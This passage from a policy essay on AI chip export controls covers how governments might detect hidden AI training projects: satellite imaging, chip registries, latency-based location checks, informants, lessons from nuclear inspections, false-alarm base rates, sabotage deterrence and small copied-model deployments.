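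Other critics think the controls are too weak. Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill's inspections would be "periodic", and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The Senate has tried to get insiders to report smugglers through the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That could be a very large sum in a case the size of Super Micro's.

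Kemp argues that nuclear export controls achieve little once a country can make what it needs from ordinary goods. His objection applies well to the small processors in Russian drones, but not yet to AI chips.

Diplomacy can also hinder enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that inspectors had questioned about missing chips. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a quarrel with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The Commerce Department answered that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Such delays may also help Russia, because Chinese resellers offer restricted chips to Russian customers.

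## How a hidden AI project could be detected

A government can't cut off a secret AI project that it doesn't know about. At the frontier, such a project would be hard to hide. A training run like the Grok 4 example needs about 200 megawatts of electricity, a large building and many people as well as the chips. Each of these leaves traces:

| What the project gives off | Who could notice | How the project could hide it |
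|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Investigators with customs and sales records, keepers of a chip registry | Front companies, smuggled or older chips |
| Construction | Analysts of satellite images and building permits | Reusing a factory, as xAI did openly in Memphis |
| Electricity use and waste heat | Power companies, analysts of infrared images | A private power plant, a site that looks like a smelter |
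| Recruitment | Informants, former colleagues, spies | Hiring only at home, isolating the staff |
| Messages and network traffic | Agencies that intercept communications | Keeping the whole run in one building |
| Rented computing power | The cloud company | False identities, many small rentals |

### What satellites show

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the machinery that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that this machinery makes large data centres easy to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one search. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

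That search began with a published clue, which Iran or North Korea would be unlikely to provide. An intelligence agency would have better pictures, but it would need to look regularly, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Power lines could also reveal a hidden project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that they are visible even in public satellite images. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure that nobody had converted one into a data centre. A state could also avoid needing these lines by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors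 on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts.

Smaller sites are much harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out what would be visible at different sizes:

| Computing power | Electricity | Cooling | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A small building with far too much cooling |
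| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reveal data centres down to about 10 megawatts. Their estimate rests on one program, by Joshua Clymer, that sorts satellite images. It recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and they accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that if a state deliberately hid a site, nobody could rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

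A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show who is using the machines. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave this unknown. Satellites would therefore be unlikely to expose a front company renting part of a well-known site in Malaysia. The cloud company is better placed to detect the project, because it already records chip-hours, power and network use for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that used such records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work.

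### Following the chips

Investigators can also start with the sellers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes how people who trade in nuclear goods use front companies and forged documents but still leave traces in public records. Chip smugglers leave similar traces, which researchers used to identify the Chinese resellers that supply Russia.

Koopmanschap and Barten used such records to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace most of the others, leaving about a million untraced. That is about seven times the number needed in the Grok 4 example, so the count can't rule out a secret frontier project. But the untraced chips are probably spread among a great many owners.

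A registry that identified each new chip and recorded every change of owner would reduce the number of missing chips. This is practical because few factories make advanced chips. The registry would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers had already moved into China by the end of 2025.

A location check would show whether a registered chip was still where its owner claimed. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal can travel faster than light,

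greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to an AI chip and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Pyongyang, about 4,700 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 31 milliseconds. Servers in other places can narrow the area further.

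Timing a chip's reply to a server gives only the chip's maximum distance from that server. A slow network makes the chip seem farther away than it is, so a late reply doesn't prove that it is far away. The method also works badly near borders. The Chinese city of Dandong is just across a river from North Korea, and the delay couldn't reliably show which bank a chip was on. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another computer could answer in its place. If the owner simply disconnected the chip, the lack of a reply would be suspicious but wouldn't reveal where the chip had gone.

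Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain suitable security hardware, but North Korea's old P100s don't, and American law may not require location checks even on new chips.

### Informants and intercepted messages

Secret projects also depend on people keeping quiet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find one. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an intelligence agency could notice if several of them stopped publishing or moved abroad. It suggests offering informants large rewards, like those the American financial regulator pays to people who report fraud, and asylum for them and their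 families.

Asylum would matter a great deal to a North Korean engineer, whose relatives the state could punish, but getting those relatives out would be the hard part. A state that has to hire foreigners is easier to penetrate, because foreign staff have friends and former employers in other countries.

Intercepted messages might reveal orders for cooling equipment or complaints about faulty chips. Training creates little outside traffic if all the chips are in one building. If the project splits training between sites, the sites have to exchange results, which eavesdroppers could look for. But each site is then smaller and harder to see from above.

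### What nuclear inspectors missed

IAEA inspectors had been working in Iraq for years before the 1991 war. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how Iraq ran its secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they visited. The inspectors' job was to check that declared nuclear material was still where it should be, and they had little authority to look elsewhere. The IAEA discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat.

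The governments that wrote these rules in the early 1970s assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites and report them. They also thought that most countries couldn't build all the necessary plants alone, and that few would let inspectors move around freely. Libya, Syria and Iran later built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing.

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran had an enrichment plant at Natanz. Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about Natanz and a second secret site at Arak, though the group usually gets the credit for exposing both. Iran declared another secret site, at Fordow, in 2009, reportedly after learning that Western agencies had found it.

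Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it in 2007, and the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. American officials said in 2008 that Syria had disguised the building's shape and cooled the reactor with water from the Euphrates, so it had no cooling towers. A data centre beside a large river might also be able to do without cooling towers.

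Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, Iran and North Korea, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of the four countries. Intelligence agencies also missed things. Foreign scientists saw North Korea's enrichment hall in 2010 because the country's officials decided to show it to them.

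After Iraq, the IAEA began testing for traces of nuclear material, and many countries signed an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit suspicious places at short notice. No country is known to have built a secret enrichment or plutonium plant while under such a protocol, but Baker calls the system nearly untested because hardly any country has tried to build one. Testing for traces is a great help, and inspectors have used it to find uranium particles at three sites where Iran had declared no nuclear work. An AI project leaves no comparable traces. If a government removed the chips from a building, inspectors might find unusually thick power cables, but no sign of what anyone had trained there.

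### Proposals modelled on the nuclear system

Baker argues with cautious optimism that the problems of checking large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators solved, provided that governments prepare. He says they would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and should start with a modest system that they can quickly strengthen, as they did with nuclear inspections.

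*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while nobody has an equivalent way to show what harm an AI system might do. This is a good objection to treaties about what models can do, but it matters less for a treaty about chips, which inspectors can count.

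*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to check that countries regulate frontier AI properly. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with approved rules import the best chips. The agreement would begin with a registry and random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Belfield notes that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear item that supplier countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

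Belfield's plan offers access to chips to persuade countries to join the agreement. That incentive might work well for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, but North Korea is unlikely to get legal access even if it signs. The agreement would affect North Korea mainly by making its potential suppliers keep better records. Belfield also admits that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites made huge clusters unnecessary.

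Much of the technology for such agreements doesn't exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones most important for a treaty are the least developed. Governments can already inspect buildings and study trade data, but a secure meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip production may be less concentrated and harder to control.

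Scher addresses the harder problem of limiting research as well as chips. He assumes that countries have agreed to stop developing superintelligence and asks how they could catch anyone who continued. His 28 suggestions include interviews, international search warrants and software that reviews a laboratory's code. But about half of the innovations behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

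Some ideas tested on eight chips will fail at a larger scale, and trying them on a big cluster would make the project more visible. Inspectors could also check the code on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. This would stop a secret team from borrowing those clusters, but not from using its own. Scher expects detection to become harder if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts who might talk.

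### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose there are 1,000 large facilities in the world and one of them houses a secret AI project. This is a realistic number, since one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325. Analysts have a test that detects the secret site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. They can expect about ten false alarms, because 1 per cent of 999 is 9.99. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

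0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99) = 8 per cent

The test sounds accurate, but innocent facilities are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms. A second test with the same error rates helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

| Test | Chance of catching the secret site | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1,000 facilities | 90% | 10 | 8% |
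| Two independent tests, 1,000 facilities | 81% | 0.1 | 89% |
| Two tests that share half their false alarms | 81% | 5 | 14% |
| One test, 20,000 facilities | 90% | 200 | 0.4% |
| Two independent tests, 20,000 facilities | 81% | 2 | 29% |

The two-test rows count a site only if both tests flag it. The tests must be independent of each other. Heat and electricity use work poorly together because a smelter would set off both. A suspicious chip shipment and a satellite image work better, since a smelter has no reason to buy AI chips. The last two rows show the results when analysts must also consider smaller data centres, of which there may be 10,000 to 30,000. These rows are generous to the tests, which would probably miss more hidden projects of that size.

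Visiting only the facilities that fail both tests also makes inspectors more likely to miss the real site. If they instead visited every facility that failed either test, they would catch it 99 per cent of the time but make about 20 needless visits. That might be acceptable for an inspection system. Baker describes a similar approach in nuclear work, with cheap methods to pick out suspicious places and expensive ones to examine them.

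The error rates in the example are invented. The IAEA aims to detect 90 to 95 per cent of diversions of its most sensitive material, but Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from electricity use. The example also assumes that a secret site exists. If there is only a one in ten chance that it does, the probability that an alarm from a single test is real falls from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

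### What happens after an alarm

A false alarm in a country that accepts inspections leads to little more than a wasted trip. But if the country is hostile, outsiders may have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a building they can't enter. If they attacked based on the single test in the example, about 11 out of 12 targets would be innocent.

Economic pressure is safer but may not achieve much. It works better on the companies that supply a secret project than on North Korea itself, which has few new sanctions left to fear. Russia and China can also block new sanctions at the UN.

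Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one power seemed about to gain overwhelming superiority through AI, or to lose control of it, its rivals would disable the project. They would start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly use malware against the cooling or power supply of the data centre, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Each power would know that its rivals could do this, so none would try to race ahead.

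*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States and China are already close to a standoff in which each could attack the other's AI projects, because large data centres are easy to see and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments state clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspections.

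The threat of sabotage is more convincing than the claim that it would bring stability. A training run looks much like other heavy use of the same chips, so a rival may not know when a project has become dangerous. Secret sabotage doesn't deter anyone who mistakes it for an ordinary fault, and open sabotage might start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the developers have kept copies of their work. For example, after the strike on Iran's AI platform in April 2026, officials said its software had survived.

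Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping chips away from rogue states rather than relying on this kind of deterrence. They say such deterrence requires rational actors and would mean little if rogue regimes obtained large numbers of chips.

Stronger states have attacked weaker ones' nuclear projects where there was no mutual deterrence. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria. In 2025 it began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States then joined in. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but Saddam Hussein became more determined to get a bomb after the attack on Iraq's. North Korea would be a far more dangerous target because it can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so an AI project there might be too risky to destroy even if it were easy to find.

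### A copied model on a few servers

These methods mainly detect projects that build large models. Someone who only runs a copy of an existing model needs no new facility or special power line. A server with eight H100s uses about 11 kilowatts, including cooling, and can run a good open-weight model. The 80 servers that a Chinese reseller offered to Russian customers would need roughly a megawatt, about a tenth of the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect.

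A state can download the model over a single internet connection without buying it or contacting its developer, and a courier can carry it across a border on a disk. The servers that run it can then stay offline. A registry might show that some chips were missing, but the few servers involved would be hard to distinguish from the many that smugglers have already moved. Investigators would be more likely to learn about the model from someone who had worked with it, or from malware it had helped to write.
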